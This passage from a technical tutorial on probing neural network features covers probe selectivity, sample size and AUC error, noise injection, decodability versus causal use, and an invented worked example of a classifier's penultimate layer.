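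*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task rather trivial and unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by description length instead of accuracy. Selectivity is best treated as a test of the probe rather than a measure of how much information the features hold.

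### Nonlinear probes and sample size

If a linear probe fails, a small nonlinear one can show whether the attribute is still encoded nonlinearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained networks on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, and found that a two-layer probe improved on the linear one by at most about 0.75 percentage points. Such a small difference suggests that the linear probe missed little.

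A failed probe may also have had too little data. Suppose a binary attribute separates two equally common groups by a distance $\Delta$, measured in standard deviations of noise that is equal in all $d$ directions. A simple probe uses the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors as its weight vector. With $n$ training inputs, the averages contain sampling noise, and the probe's accuracy on new inputs is about

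$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+4d/n}}\right).$$

For $\Delta=1$ and 512 activations, the best possible accuracy is 69%. The probe reaches 56% with 200 training images and 68% with 10,000.

The test set must be large enough too. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat a probe as a statistical test and warn that a null result may mean "underpowered" rather than "absent". If the features reveal nothing, the AUC on $n_+$ inputs with the attribute and $n_-$ without it varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

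$$\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}.$$

If the attribute is absent, the standard error of the AUC is 0.058 with 50 inputs of each kind and 0.006 with 5,000 of each. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore compatible with chance in the smaller test but strong evidence in the larger one that the attribute survives.

### Adding noise in steps

Once a probe can recover the attribute, researchers can measure how faint the attribute is. They add Gaussian noise of increasing size to the features, refit the probe at each step, and record the noise level at which its score drops. The bound on information in noisy features explains why contraction within classes lowers this level. Researchers should state the noise relative to the distances between class means, so that the result doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

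Storing activations can add unnoticed rounding noise that makes a faint attribute look removed. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds any number between 1 and 2 to a multiple of 1/128, which can erase the small shift an attribute causes before anyone fits a probe. Researchers looking for faint attributes should store activations at higher precision.

### Whether the network uses the attribute

Being able to decode an attribute from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on MultiNLI sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. In one architecture, a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, as the probe's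 accuracy was only 61.4% when the same architecture started from random ones.

To test whether a network uses an attribute, researchers have to change the features and observe the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counts up to ten objects. The network keeps a separate feature vector for each patch of the image. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches recovered the count only weakly, yet replacing the vectors could change the prediction, so a weak probe score doesn't rule out that the network uses the attribute.

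At the penultimate layer of a classifier, the test is to calculate how much a change in the attribute changes the class scores. If moving an animal to the right changes the feature vector by $\delta$, it changes the score of class $c$ by $\langle w_c,\delta\rangle$. Under full neural collapse, this change is zero for any $\delta$ orthogonal to the centred class means.

In earlier layers, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the features. They should compare the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random directions of similar variance, as *Refit the Probe* does. In its transformer on the odd-or-even task, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points, while removing the random directions barely lowered it.

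A probe that is good at finding a faint attribute may be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. On held-out data, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's squared error. But changing the features along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output, while changing them along the ridge probe's directions affected it mostly as predicted. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of such interventions. That makes sense for testing whether the model uses an attribute, but accuracy on new inputs is the better guide to whether the features still contain it.

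### An invented case

In this invented example, a cat, dog and horse classifier has 512 activations in its penultimate layer. The class means lie at distance 1 from their centre. Horizontal position is independent of species and scaled to have variance 1. Each unit of position shifts the features by 0.02 in a direction at right angles to the class means, and every direction has noise with standard deviation 0.01. The best possible $R^2$ for predicting position from the features is therefore $0.0004/0.0005=0.80$.

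The researchers fit a ridge probe on 4,000 new photographs and test it on 1,000 others. They use $\lambda=1{,}000$, which worked well on an earlier layer where the variation within classes was 100 times wider. At this layer, $\lambda/n$ is 0.25 and the variance along the position direction is 0.0005, so $\kappa$ is about 0.002 and $R^2$ is 0.003.

| Check | Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
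| Raw probe | $R^2=0.003$ | This probe can't read position, for an unknown reason. |
| Collapse on the same photographs | NC1 = 0.00013, ratio of traces = 0.05 | The features of these photographs have contracted. |
| Subtract class means | $R^2=0.003$ | Differences between species did not cause the failure. |
| Multiply the features by 100, same $\lambda$ | $R^2=0.78$ | Position is present, and the penalty hid it. |
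| Shuffle positions within each species | $R^2$ no higher than 0 | The 0.78 doesn't come from species or memorisation. |
| Earlier layer | $R^2=0.78$ | Position shrank along with the other variation between the two layers. |
| Untrained copy, tuned penalty | $R^2=0.60$ | Training made position easier to decode, but the architecture explains much of the score. |
| Nonlinear probe | $R^2=0.78$ | There is no sign of further information in nonlinear form. |
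| 40,000 training photographs | $R^2=0.80$ | Limited data caused the small remaining shortfall. |
| Add noise of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | Best possible $R^2$ = 0.67, 0.13 and 0.04 | Position is faint: noise of 0.1 hides it but leaves species almost perfectly readable. |
| Shift the features along the position direction | No change in class scores | The final classifier doesn't use position. |

If the $R^2$ had stayed near zero after rescaling, the researchers would have needed to state how small a signal they could have detected. With 4,000 training photographs, 1,000 test photographs and an unpenalised probe, they would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing a signal whose best possible $R^2$ is 0.03. They could have concluded that any linearly readable trace of position was probably weaker than that, but not that the network had removed position completely.
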